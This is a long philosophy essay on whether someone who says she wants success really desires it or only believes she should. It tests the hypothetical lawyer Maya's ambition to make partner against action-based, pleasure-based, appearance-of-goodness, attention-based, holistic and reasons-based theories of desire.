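# Wanting a goal and believing that one should want it

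## What is in question when someone says they want success

To want something, or in philosophers' more usual term to desire it, is to be in a state of mind that tends to show in what a person does, feels and thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge for one if she has to wait, find the thought of tea pleasant, keep thinking about it, and judge that tea seems a good idea. With tea these signs usually occur together, and nobody asks whether Nora really wants it. With larger goals, such as a career or a reputation, some of the signs can be present without the others. A person may work towards such a goal for years and speak well of it, but feel very little at the prospect of reaching it. Often parents, teachers or friends were praising the goal long before she was old enough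 to choose it. It can then be unclear whether she wants it or only believes that she should.

Suppose Maya, a junior lawyer, says she wants to become a partner, one of the lawyers who own her firm and share its profits. She has heard since childhood that she should aim for something like this. She works long hours and answers without hesitation when people ask about her plans.

Even if what she says is true, it conveys less than one might think. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt listed things that "A wants to X" does not rule out, in a passage quoted in Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. A may feel nothing at the prospect of doing X, may be unaware of wanting to do it, may believe that he does not want to, may also want to refrain from it, and may not "really" want to do it. Part of the reason is that philosophers use "want" so broadly. Gary Watson (1975), in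 *Free Agency*, counts as a want virtually any motivational factor that can help to explain an intentional action. On that usage, Maya's long hours show that she wants something, but not what she wants or in what way she wants it.

### What could lie behind the words

Maya may have an intrinsic desire for partnership, meaning that she wants it at least partly for its own sake. The Stanford entry gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, but also because he would sleep badly otherwise. His desire is still intrinsic. If this describes Maya correctly, partnership would still attract her somewhat even if she came to think that it would bring her no money or approval.

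She may instead have an instrumental desire, and want partnership only as a means to something else, such as a secure income or an end to her mother's questions. In that case, her interest in partnership should fade if someone showed her a quicker way to the same thing.

A realizer desire is a desire for something that would be an instance of what one wants. It is easy to confuse with an instrumental desire, which is for a means to what one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with someone who has been woken by a drunken reveller and wants not to act on the urge to shout at him. Keeping quiet is a means if the reason is that shouting might bring rocks through the window, but if the person wants to be civil and tolerant, keeping quiet is itself an instance of civil behaviour. Maya may want professional success, and making partner may be what success consists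 in at a firm like hers. She could then want success intrinsically and be flexible about its form, so that a judgeship might do as well.

These are all desires for partnership. Maya's words might instead express an evaluative belief that partnership is good, or that she should want or pursue it. In *Reasons and Passions*, T. M. Scanlon (2002) uses himself as an example of someone who has such a belief without the desire. He sees that exercise would improve his health and that this is a reason to exercise, but he has no desire to. His wife sees the same reason and has a strong desire to exercise. He thinks at least part of the difference is that the prospect of better health insistently occurs to her as a reason. If Maya resembles Scanlon, she can make a good case for partnership, and believe it, without feeling drawn to partnership.

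Watson also separates valuing from desiring, but his clearest cases are of people who desire something without thinking it good. A squash player in the middle of a humiliating defeat wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so. Such cases do not show that a person can think something good without desiring it, which is the possibility that matters for Maya. Watson denies that possibility because he broadly accepts the Platonic picture, on which to think a thing good is already to desire it. So philosophers disagree about whether an evaluative belief can exist without the corresponding desire, and Scanlon's example will persuade only those who accept his report about himself.

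Maya could also be wrong about what she wants. A self-ascription is the judgment "I want this", spoken or not. Krista Lawlor (2009) remarks in *Knowing What One Wants* that some people are so uncomfortable not knowing what they want that they cling to their first self-ascription and try to live by it. Maya may have done this at fifteen, in which case she would be sincere but mistaken.

Perhaps Maya wants to want partnership, which would be a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt's example is a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. Maya may wish she had the ambition of her more driven colleagues. In that case she does have a desire, but it is for a change in herself rather than a place in the partnership.

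### Believing that one wants, and believing that one should

Someone who suspects that Maya "only believes" she wants partnership could have either of two beliefs in mind. "I believe that I want to be a partner" is about Maya's mind, and its truth depends only on whether she has that desire, however good or bad a partner's life may be. "I believe that I should want to be a partner" is about value, and it can be true or false whether or not she has the desire. She could hold the second belief and reject the first without contradicting herself, as people do when they say that they ought to want to exercise but don't want to.

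Whether to pursue a goal can depend on whether one wants it. Lawlor describes Katherine, a young mother who hears the words "have another" in her head while watching her son sleep. Katherine has to decide whether to aim at a second child, and she also faces the distinct question of whether she wants one. Lawlor observes that the two questions often blur, partly because people often don't consider what they want until they are already deciding what to pursue.

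Maya might blur this distinction when a friend asks whether she wants to be a partner. She considers the income, the standing and the more interesting cases, concludes that partnership is well worth wanting, and answers yes. She has answered a question about value and reported the result as a fact about her mind. The report may still be correct, since people often want what they judge worth wanting, and some philosophers hold that considering a thing's merits is the normal way to find out whether one wants it. But Maya would give the same answer, just as sincerely, if her desires had never followed her judgment. And if she took that judgment from her parents, what she reports as her own desire is basically their opinion of partnership.

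### Several states at once

So far, there is no need to choose between "desire" and "belief". Watson points out that a person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, and because eating is pleasant. This one desire has three sources that are at least partly independent. Maya's case could easily be as mixed. She might believe that partnership is good, want it mildly for its own sake, want it much more for the approval it would bring, and wish that her motives were purer.

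Few combinations are impossible. If Maya wants partnership merely as a means, by definition she does not also want it intrinsically. If "I want to be a partner" is plainly false of her, she has no desire for partnership of any kind. It is hard to see how that could be true if she deliberately works towards partnership, since on Watson's broad usage she then wants it at least as a means. In practice, she seems more likely to make a subtler mistake. She may be right that she wants partnership but wrong about why, taking an instrumental desire for an intrinsic one, or she may overrate how strongly she wants it.

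Watson notes that "what one most wants" can mean either what one desires most strongly or what one values most. On a given evening, Maya may value partnership above everything else within her reach but have a stronger desire to go home at six.

### Quiet desires, and direction of fit

Maya may want partnership even if she feels nothing when she thinks about it on a particular day. A standing desire is one that a person has even while it plays no part in her thought or action, whereas an occurrent desire is playing some part at the moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ben, who for two or three months wants new skates but thinks of them only now and then. Someone who gets up and makes breakfast while thinking longingly of bed has an occurrent desire to stay there, even though she doesn't act on it. A desire of which the person is unaware is also occurrent if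 it is currently causing behaviour.

Some philosophers reply that only occurrent desires are real, and that a "standing desire" is just a disposition to produce them. The argument against them is that standing desires explain people's reactions. Nora is delighted to notice a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen because she already wanted to try new kinds. Similarly, if Maya pays close attention whenever a partner announces a retirement, a standing desire would explain it. But anyone can defend a doubtful want by saying that it is there in the background, and this defence gets weaker each time the desire should have had an effect and did not. Beliefs also persist unnoticed, so if Maya says a goal has "always been at the back of my mind", she may believe in it without desiring it.

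A more general way to tell beliefs from desires is by their direction of fit. Sobel and Copp (2001) retell Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration of this in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases do not match the list, the mistake is in what the man did, but if they do not match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it ought to change when it does not match the facts, while a desire is like the list because a mismatch gives the person a reason to change the facts.

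Michael Smith turned this metaphor into a claim about how the two states behave. Roughly, a belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*, while a desire that *p* tends to last and disposes the person to bring *p* about. Suppose the firm announces its new partners and Maya's name is missing. If she believed that she had made partner, she stops believing it, but a desire to make partner may well survive and lead her to keep working toward it.

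This helps less with Maya, because Smith compares a belief and a desire with the same content. People suspect her of believing that being a partner would be good, not that she is one. A refusal from the firm is no evidence against that belief, so both the belief and her desire could survive it. A better test would be a frank account from several partners of how little they enjoy their lives. If Maya accepts their account, she should become less confident that partnership is worth having. If she still wants to be a partner, she had something besides the belief. If she stops wanting it, she may still have had a real desire, since a real desire can depend on a judgment about its object.

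Sobel and Copp doubt that Smith's test works even in simple cases. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, and her desire that they do well disappears once they start losing, but it was still a desire. (By the same reasoning, Maya may have wanted partnership even if the wish fades soon after a refusal.) Nicole is certain that God exists and goes on believing even though she concedes that the evil in the world makes it appear otherwise. These examples reflect a dilemma about the "perception" in Smith's formula. If the perception is already a belief, he has used belief to explain belief. If it is only an appearance, people can discount it, as an experienced driver discounts the puddles that seem to lie on a hot, dry road. Alex Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, also rejects Smith's analysis and explains the distinction in terms of norms, although Sobel and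 Copp had argued that normative versions face much the same difficulty. The direction-of-fit metaphor seems harmless as a reminder that beliefs can be false while desires can only go unfulfilled, but it is not a reliable way to tell a person's beliefs from their desires.

### Existence, origin and ownership

A friend who tells Maya "you only want it because your parents told you to" probably means that she doesn't want it. But the sentence literally means that she does want it, and that the desire came from her parents. Whether a person has a desire, what caused it, and whether it is their own are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

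A desire can be real even if it came from other people's influence. If outside influence disqualified a desire, people would have very few left. Some desires may be innate, such as those for pleasure, food and gentle touch, but the Stanford entry says that many intrinsic desires clearly are not. Nobody is born wanting the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win. On one account, even a child's intrinsic desire for its mother's presence is learned, because her presence so regularly comes before being fed and changed.

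Maya's upbringing does matter as evidence, because it offers a second explanation for what she says. A girl who often hears that she will want to be a partner one day may come to want this, or may only learn to say that she does. Anyone who knows about her childhood has reason to give her words somewhat less weight and to look for other signs that she wants it.

Ownership is harder, because "her own" has more than one sense. Scanlon describes a broad sense in which everything in a person's mental life belongs to that person, whatever caused it. Even a desire that neuroscientists produced by stimulating his brain would be his in this sense. Frankfurt thought this true but unhelpful, and looked for a stricter sense that allows people to be passive towards some of what goes on in their own minds. Watson's example of a man who regards his sexual inclinations as the work of the devil fits this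 description. The man has the desires but sees in them no reason whatever to act. Maya might feel her ambition every day and regard it in the same way, as her parents' project and no reason for her to act.

Scanlon gives a reason to doubt that an attitude's origin decides even whether it is strictly a person's own. Imagine that a neuroscientist makes a man feel a moment's hatred for certain people. This reveals nothing about him, since anyone would react the same way to the stimulation. Now imagine that she changes him permanently, so that he is angry whenever things go well for those people. Scanlon concludes that he has become a morally worse person, just as he would have if bitter experience had changed him, because what counts is the attitude's content rather than its source.

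That verdict concerns moral appraisal, which Scanlon distinguishes from the question of what makes a desire part of who someone is. One could accept what he says about hatred and still feel that an ambition instilled by others is not fully Maya's. But one answer he mentions to that question is that a desire may truly be part of a person because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, regardless of how it began. By that standard, an ambition that started with Maya's parents could have since become her own, if she has built enough of her life around it.

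## What the main theories of desire say about the case

According to most theories of desire, a desire consists in one of its usual signs, such as Nora's making herself tea or her pleasure at the thought of it, and the other signs are its effects. When some of the signs are missing, the theories can conflict over whether there is a desire.

Three versions of Maya's case show where the theories disagree. In the first, she works hard to become a partner but takes no pleasure in the prospect. In the second, she daydreams happily about being a partner but does very little to become one. In the third, she praises partnership whenever asked, and believes what she says, but neither works for it nor feels anything about it.

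### Desire as a disposition to act

On the simplest action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A disposition is a tendency that may not show on a given day, so the theory allows that people can want things they aren't trying to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango when there are none in the house and she isn't willing to go shopping. She isn't trying to get a mango, but she would get one if it were less trouble. Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get" would therefore be too strict as a definition.

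This definition lets in too much. A woman who stutters is disposed to act in a way that brings about stuttering, but she doesn't want to stutter. The usual fix is to add the person's beliefs to the definition. Michael Smith defends a version on which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On Robert Stalnaker's version, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025), a person with a desire is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy it if her beliefs were true. The woman no longer counts as wanting to stutter, because she isn't disposed to do whatever she thinks would make her stutter. The fix also allows for mistaken beliefs. If Maya wrongly believes that the firm promotes whoever works the longest hours, and stays late for that reason, her late nights still express a desire for partnership.

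Most philosophers rely on some theory of this kind when they discuss action and decision-making, but they seldom defend it in detail. For this reason, Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their introduction to the essay collection *The Nature of Desire*, call it the main dogma about desire. Its best support is probably the role of desires in explaining what people do. If Maya volunteered for a dull case because she thought it would impress the partners, a desire to impress them completes the explanation, whatever she was feeling at the time. On this theory, people can also recognise desires in creatures whose feelings are unknown. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that if an advanced alien species made contact, humans could plausibly know that its members had desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

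Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample to the belief-mediated version. Suppose a nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, which means missing both serves and losing the point. The belief can unsettle her so much that she becomes disposed to serve in exactly that way. She is now disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, so by the definition she wants to double-fault, and obviously she doesn't. The belief condition was meant to exclude mere tics like the stutter, but it doesn't exclude this disposition, which the belief itself causes.

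Ruth Millikan and David Papineau try to avoid this problem by defining desires in terms of their biological function. A desire's function is to produce actions that satisfy it, just as a heart's function is to pump blood even when it pumps badly. This seems a good answer to Stampe, because although the tennis player's belief causes a double fault, that is not its function, so the belief is not a desire.

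The belief-mediated theory does not help with a problem that bears directly on Maya. John McDowell, Scanlon and others hold that judging something to be good can move a person to act without any earlier desire. If they are right, the Maya who works hard may be working only because she judges that she should. But that judgment would dispose her to do whatever she believes will lead to partnership, which is all the theory requires for wanting it. The theory then could not draw the distinction her friends are asking about. Moving people to act may also be one of the functions of a judgment of goodness, so Millikan and Papineau may face the same difficulty. Defenders can reply that no belief moves anyone by itself, but that is a large claim and needs its own argument. They can also add something to the definition of desire that judgments of goodness lack, such as pleasure, but then they give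 up the idea that a desire is only a disposition to act.

The theory may also leave out some real desires. The Stanford entry gives the example of wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. Maya could have this kind of desire about the partners' vote. She cannot bring about a decision that owes nothing to her efforts, so it is hard to see what she would be disposed to do. An action-based theorist can call this a wish instead of a desire, or say that she still has a disposition to act, but one that a reasonable person is unlikely ever to act on.

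On any of these action-based definitions, the Maya who works hard wants partnership if her work is aimed at it. The daydreamer is harder to judge. She may be like Janet, ready to act if it were less trouble. She may also be disposed to pursue partnership and equally disposed to protect her evenings. In *Desires and Dispositions*, Ashwell (2009) argues that a single thing can have conflicting dispositions, as when someone wants coffee for the taste but also wants to avoid it so that they can sleep. So the daydreamer may want partnership even if she does little to get it. But if a senior partner offers to put her name forward and she never answers the email, it starts to look as if she lacks the disposition. Millikan and Papineau can still say that she wants partnership, because on their theories a desire may fail to dispose a person to do anything. The Maya who only praises partnership is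 acting too, but talking is the wrong kind of action unless she thinks the praise will help get her promoted.

### Two senses of "want"

Some philosophers think that action-based theories describe only one sense of "want". Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, takes an example from Justin Gosling. A man who has been working all morning longs to go for a walk, but a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company. He visits the acquaintance with a sinking heart and says afterwards that he did not want to go at all. Someone might reply that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk. Both remarks sound true, but they would contradict each other if "want" meant the same thing in both, so Heathwood concludes that the word has a different meaning in each.

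G. F. Schueler distinguishes a "philosophers' sense" of "desire", in which anything that moves a person to act is a desire, from a more ordinary sense in which people often do things they have no desire to do. Wayne Davis makes much the same distinction between volitive and appetitive desires. People have volitive desires for reasons, and form them partly in response to judgments of value. Anyone who intends to do something has a volitive desire to do it. If someone has an appetitive desire for something, it appeals to them and they view it with pleasure. Davis thinks that appetitive desires influence volitive ones but not the reverse. If so, Maya's decision to pursue partnership would not by itself make partnership appeal to her.

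Heathwood distinguishes "behavioral" desire from desire in the "genuine-attraction" sense. The strength of a behavioral desire depends on what the person would choose, while the strength of an attraction depends on how much the thing appeals to her. So a person's strongest behavioral desire may be for something that hardly appeals to her. Heathwood takes attraction to be a different way of relating to the thing wanted, not a warm feeling that accompanies some behavioral desires.

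Heathwood uses the distinction to defend the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires. A smoker who gives up cigarettes and has intense cravings for a month poses a difficulty for that theory. At every moment of the month he most wants, in the behavioral sense, not to smoke, and he gets what he wants, but the month is still a bad one. Heathwood's solution is that getting what one wants makes one's life better only if one is genuinely attracted to it. If he is right, the Maya who works hard could make partner and be no better off for it, though she might still benefit from things that partnership led to, if those attracted her.

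One could say that the hard worker wants partnership in the behavioral sense, the daydreamer wants it in the genuine-attraction sense, and the Maya who merely praises it wants it in neither. But some philosophers think that only one of these senses describes real desire. Defenders of pleasure-based theories hold that desire consists in something like the attraction, and that action is only a common result of it.

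### Desire as pleasure

Galen Strawson explored a theory that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be the case and displeased when it seems not to be. He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and intensely interested in the local weather. They cannot behave in any way and have no disposition to, but they still seem able to want sunshine. If they can, desire does not require a disposition to act.

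Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, adds a case from David Lewis. A madman feels pain as other people do, but his mind is wired so that pain moves him to keep his hand over the flame. Action-based theories imply that he wants the pain to continue. Smithies finds it more plausible that he wants it to stop and that his unusual wiring keeps this desire from moving him. Both cases depend on readers' reactions to creatures very unlike themselves, and an action-based theorist can call the Weather Watchers' attitudes wishes. This reply is harder to make about the madman, because his pain feels just like anyone else's.

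Carolyn Morillo reached a pleasure-based theory partly through neuroscience. She argued that desires must be distinct from the actions they explain. She then identified episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine in the brain's reward system, which she took to be the event that combines with belief to cause action. Philosophers assign that causal role to desire, so she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Later evidence counts against identifying pleasure with dopamine release. The Stanford entry cites findings that rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes. Smithies describes related experiments by Kent Berridge, in which rats with raised dopamine ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips no more often when they ate it. Rats with depleted dopamine could starve beside their food, yet showed the usual signs of pleasure when someone fed them. These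 findings are a problem for Morillo's argument, which requires dopamine release and pleasure to be the same event, but Strawson's theory makes no such claim about the brain.

Davis and Timothy Schroeder object more generally that pleasure is normally an effect of satisfying a desire, and an effect can't be identical with its cause. The objection seems stronger against Morillo, who equates desires with episodes of pleasure, than against Strawson, because a disposition to feel pleasure can help cause the pleasure someone later feels.

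Strawson himself worried that people sometimes get what they wanted and feel nothing. Smithies thinks the theory can survive this. He imagines Barbara, who is depressed without knowing it and is watching bossaball in a bar. She asks the bartender to leave the game on, but feels nothing when he does. Her depression masks her disposition to be pleased without removing it. The same could be true of the Maya who works hard. After years of long hours, she may be too exhausted to enjoy any prospect, including one she really wants. This is difficult to check because, as Smithies concedes, it is hard to say in general how a masked disposition differs from one that has disappeared.

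A different case leads Smithies to revise the theory. Charlotte wants to see bossaball again, but only because she doesn't know whether she ever will. She would lose interest if she learned either that she would get the chance or that she wouldn't. So she has a desire without any lasting disposition to feel pleased at the belief that it will be satisfied. Smithies proposes that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines having it, or displeasure in what one imagines when one imagines not having it. On this view, Maya can tell whether she wants to be a partner by imagining being one and noticing how she feels about it now, without predicting how she would feel as a partner in ten years' time. Smithies counts this as a further advantage of his theory.

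He says that the pleasure must be in the thing imagined. People can enjoy imagining the gruesome scenes in a horror film without taking any pleasure in what the scenes contain. The daydreaming Maya might similarly enjoy having a story to escape into on the train home, and would enjoy one about being an astronaut just as much. But if partnership itself pleases her when she imagines it, she wants partnership.

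One might object that this makes desires too easy to have. A man may enjoy the fantasy of leaving his work and family to live alone in the woods, and most people would deny that he wants to do it. Smithies replies that the man has a weak desire to live in the woods and a much stronger one to stay. Saying that he wants to go would be misleading, because listeners would assume that the desire was strong enough to act on. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open that the daydreaming Maya's desire for partnership may be real and still too weak to act on.

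The part of Smithies's definition about displeasure matters more for the Maya who works hard. She takes no pleasure in the thought of partnership, but she may feel sick at the thought of being passed over, and by his definition that is enough for a desire. Daniel Friedrich's chapter in Lauria and Deonna's collection contains an objection: someone can take displeasure in the thought of an accident without taking any pleasure in the thought of there being no accident. Friedrich also finds it odd to analyse desire, an attitude in favour of something, in terms of displeasure, an attitude against something. By his reasoning, Maya's dread shows that she is averse to failing but leaves open whether she wants to be a partner. Some ambitious people do seem to dread failing without clearly wanting the goal itself.

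If she feels no dread either, and exhaustion is not the explanation, the hedonic theory implies that she does not want partnership, however hard she works. Many philosophers will find this hard to accept. Fred Feldman describes a follower of Kant who wants to do his duty for its own sake and honestly reports that he gets no pleasure from it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think that such desires are conceivable. Smithies answers that if the man really takes no pleasure in the thought of doing his duty, and no displeasure in the thought of violating it, it is reasonable to deny that he wants to do it and to say that he does it because he believes it is right.

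A drawback of this answer is that Smithies has to reject the Humean theory of motivation, according to which every action comes from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. On the other hand, his description matches how people talk. Someone in Maya's position might well say, "I don't want to, I just think I should."

### Desire as an appearance of goodness

Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. Graham Oddie, in another chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, denies that this "Radioman" wants the radios to be on. Oddie contrasts him with "Radiowoman", who has the same disposition but also finds that a radio's being on seems good, so on his view she does want it on. Oddie and Stampe both hold that to desire something is for it to appear good in some way.

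An appearance is different from a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Similarly, something can still seem good to a person who believes it is bad. Oddie gives an example of the reverse, in which a person believes something is good because a reliable critic recommends it, although it does not appear good to her. People suspect something very similar about Maya, with her parents in place of the critic.

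The main argument for the theory starts from the idea that wanting something gives a person at least some reason to pursue it. A bare disposition like Radioman's does not seem to give him any reason to touch the radios. But if a desire is an appearance of goodness, it can support action in roughly the way a visual appearance supports a belief. Oddie adds that people need some evidence for their beliefs about value, just as they need sense experience for their beliefs about the physical world, and that desires could supply it. He admits this second argument isn't decisive, since certain emotions might also be appearances of value. The radio example doesn't favour his theory over every rival either, since Smithies also uses it and says that what Radioman lacks is pleasure in the thought of turning radios on.

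The argument about reasons may not support Oddie's conclusion. He concedes that Radiowoman's desire would no longer give her a reason if she learned that a demon had planted it, just as people who know about the Müller-Lyer illusion have no reason to trust how the lines look. Gregory argues in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* that appearance theories fail to benefit from the argument, and that it better supports the view that desires are a kind of belief. Shaw (2020) also finds, in *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, that existing theories linking desire to goodness do not explain how desires affect what it is rational to do.

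Suppose partnership seems good to Maya, and she discovers that it does so only because her parents praised it so often. On Oddie's theory, she still wants it. She may have lost a reason to act on the desire, but that depends on whether her parents were a poor guide to what is good, and unlike the demon, they may have been a reliable one.

Other objections are that the theory leaves out some desires. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, although they presumably have no concept of goodness. Oddie replies that his cat can see that its bowl is empty without having the concept of emptiness, so things might likewise appear good to an animal without the concept of goodness. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker object that the theory can't cover standing desires. Nothing appears good to Maya during dreamless sleep, but it would be strange to say that she stops wanting partnership every night. The obvious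 repair is to treat a standing desire as a disposition for the desired thing to appear good, which would bring the theory closer in form to Smithies's.

Many philosophers hold that people cannot desire what they believe they already have, but partnership might continue to seem good to Maya after she got it. Oddie's response is that once she is a partner, she no longer wants to become one, but she may still prefer being a partner to not being one. His theory is about this second kind of desire. If the preference vanished as soon as the firm announced its decision, he would expect her to be disappointed.

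So the daydreaming Maya probably has the desire, since partnership presumably seems good to her in her daydreams. The Maya who only praises partnership lacks the desire, because she believes it is good without its seeming good to her. The Maya who works hard wants partnership if it strikes her as good despite the missing pleasure, but not if she is relying on her parents' opinion, and the description of her doesn't settle which is true. Friedrich's own theory helps explain how something might attract a person without pleasing her. He thinks the experience of desire involves a feeling of need, the sense that one must have the thing. Someone can feel that she must have partnership without enjoying the thought of it.

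### Desire as insistent attention

Scanlon and his wife both see the case for exercise, but only she wants to exercise. He explains the difference with a theory of one kind of desire. A person desires something, in what he calls the "directed-attention" sense, if the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention turns insistently towards what seems to count in its favour. The theory is attractive because it can distinguish two people who make the same judgment when only one of them has the desire.

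This is a sufficient condition for desire, not a complete theory, and it fits occurrent desires best. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests extending it to standing desires by saying that to desire something is to be disposed to have one's attention drawn to reasons for having it or for avoiding its absence. The entry also raises a doubt. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, her attention will go to people discussing the game and to any chance of news about it. These are not reasons for Ohio State to win, but noticing them seems just as typical of desire.

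Katie's example is relevant to the Maya who works hard. She may know which partners are close to retirement and how many hours her rivals worked last month. Knowing these things isn't attending to reasons for becoming a partner, so on Scanlon's theory it doesn't count toward wanting the job, although most people would take it as a sign that she does want it. She would count as wanting it if she lay awake thinking about the humiliation of being passed over, since that would be a reason to avoid not being a partner. The Maya who daydreams clearly counts, as long as her daydreams keep returning to what is good about partnership. The Maya who merely praises partnership can give the same reasons when asked, but they don't come to mind unprompted, so she is in the same position as Scanlon is with exercise.

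### Desire as a cluster of features

On holistic theories, to desire something is to have enough of the features that typically go with desiring, rather than one particular feature. These include being disposed to act to bring it about, to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, to believe that it is good, and to attend to reasons for having it. The list could also include Katie's interest in news of the game.

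These theories come in two main forms. Functionalists such as Lewis take a desire to be an inner state that causes enough of the typical effects of desire. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson take it to be a state of the whole person, who has a desire if enough of her behaviour justifies interpreting her as having it. The two could disagree about Maya. Suppose that fear of disappointing her mother keeps her at her desk, while an unconnected vanity makes her enjoy picturing her name on the firm's letterhead. An interpretationist might find that all this fits a desire for partnership well enough. A functionalist would have more reason to hesitate, because no single state produces both signs.

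Holistic theories are better at explaining how the effects of a desire can vary while the desire stays the same. In the Stanford entry's example, someone who wants a child, Cecilia, to do well is readier to act for her when wide awake than when sleepy, and feels much worse at the thought of a dog biting her than of her catching chicken pox, even if the harm would be similar. It would be odd to conclude that the desire for her welfare keeps growing and shrinking, but a theory that measures desire by a single effect has difficulty avoiding that conclusion. On a holistic theory, one or two effects can be weak while the desire remains strong. Maya could take less pleasure in the thought of partnership during a bad winter without wanting it any less.

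The weakness of holistic theories is that they don't specify how many features are enough for a desire, or whether some count for more than others. The Maya who works hard has the disposition to act and probably the belief that partnership is good, but lacks the pleasure. The Maya who daydreams has the pleasure and the thoughts, but does little. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Eric Schwitzgebel's theory of belief, on which a person with only some of the typical dispositions is a borderline case of a believer. A similar view of desire would make both Mayas borderline cases. That answer is less satisfying than a yes or a no, but it may be more accurate, given how much people hesitate over such cases.

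### Where the theories disagree

The table assumes that the Maya who works hard is aiming at partnership and that neither exhaustion nor depression is hiding her feelings.

| To want partnership is... | Works hard without pleasure | Daydreams but does little | Praises it, neither acts nor feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about | Wants it | Wants it only if she would act given an easier chance | Does not want it |
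| to have a state whose function is to bring it about | Wants it, if such a state is behind her work | May want it, even if the state is not moving her | Shows no sign of wanting it |
| to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be so, and displeased when it seems not to be | Does not want it, unless she is disposed to be displeased at not having it | Probably wants it, unless certainty would end her interest | Does not want it |
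| to be disposed to take pleasure in imagining it, or displeasure in imagining its absence | Does not want it, unless the thought of missing out pains her | Wants it, if she enjoys the partnership and not just the daydreaming | Does not want it |
| for it to appear good | Wants it only if it strikes her as good | Wants it | Does not want it |
| to have one's attention drawn insistently to reasons for it | Wants it only if such reasons keep coming to mind | Wants it, if her daydreams dwell on such reasons | Does not want it |
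| to have enough of the typical features | Borderline | Borderline, perhaps closer to wanting it | Does not want it, since one feature is too few |

The theories disagree most about the Maya who works hard. Action-based theories count her as wanting partnership almost by definition, while pleasure-based theories deny that she wants it unless she also dreads missing out. She is also the version closest to the original example, in which Maya works long hours. Two friends may agree about everything someone like her does and feels and still disagree about whether she "really" wants success, because one is thinking of desire as motivation and the other as attraction. *What are Theories of Desire Theories of?* goes further and argues that the concept of desire behind many of these theories is ambiguous.

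The theories disagree less about the daydreamer, and in the opposite direction. Those that emphasise feeling, appearance or attention tend to count her as wanting the goal, and action-based theories can too if she would take an easy chance. Offering her one and seeing what she does would be a useful test. The same test would reveal little about the Maya who works hard, because she would take the chance whether she was drawn to partnership or only thought that she ought to pursue it. Asking her what she feels when she pictures having the job, and when she pictures losing it to someone else, would be more useful.

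None of the theories in the table gives a clear reason to say that the Maya who only praises partnership wants it. To say that she does, one would have to hold that believing something is good is a way of desiring it, or find a desire in some process that doesn't show in her actions or feelings, as a theory based on reward and learning might.

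## Whether believing that one should want something is a desire or produces one

If believing that something is good is a way of desiring it, then Maya wants partnership even in the case where she praises it but neither works for it nor feels anything about it. Socrates may have held this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it as the theory that to desire something is to believe that it is good, and traces its appeal to a common intuition. A father's judgment that it would be good to go to a parents' meeting at his child's school seems enough to motivate him to go, and if it motivates him, he presumably wants to go.

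If this theory is right, nobody can believe that a goal is good without wanting it. A friend who told Maya, "You think partnership is worth having, but you don't want it," would be contradicting himself. A weaker view is that her belief tends to produce a desire but isn't one itself.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Scanlon prefers to speak of reasons instead of goodness. He recognises an insistent kind of desire, which his wife has for exercise and he lacks, but also a broad sense of "desire" that covers anything that moves a person to act intentionally. He thinks only a judgment that they have a reason moves people in this way. So if he goes for a run for his health, he wants to run in the broad sense, even if the thought of running never attracted him.

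Alex Gregory does not posit the second kind of desire. In his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, he argues that to desire to do something is just to believe that one has a normative reason to do it, that is, that something counts in favour of doing it. The reason need not be moral or decisive. If Maya believes that the salary counts in favour of trying for partnership, she has at least some desire to try for it, even if she would much prefer to go home at six.

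Maya might think that a partner's life is good without thinking that she has any reason to pursue it. She would then want partnership according to the Socratic theory, but not according to Gregory's, which replaces goodness with reasons. His version also accounts better for people who want bad things. Someone consumed by guilt may want his own life to go worse, and he more plausibly believes that he has a reason to suffer than that his suffering would be good.

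Believing that one should *want* something differs from believing that one has a reason to pursue it. If Maya's mother would be happier with an ambitious daughter, Maya has a reason to be ambitious, but that alone does not give her a reason to become a partner. People who believe that they should want a goal usually also believe that they have a reason to pursue it, however, so Gregory's theory applies to most cases like hers.

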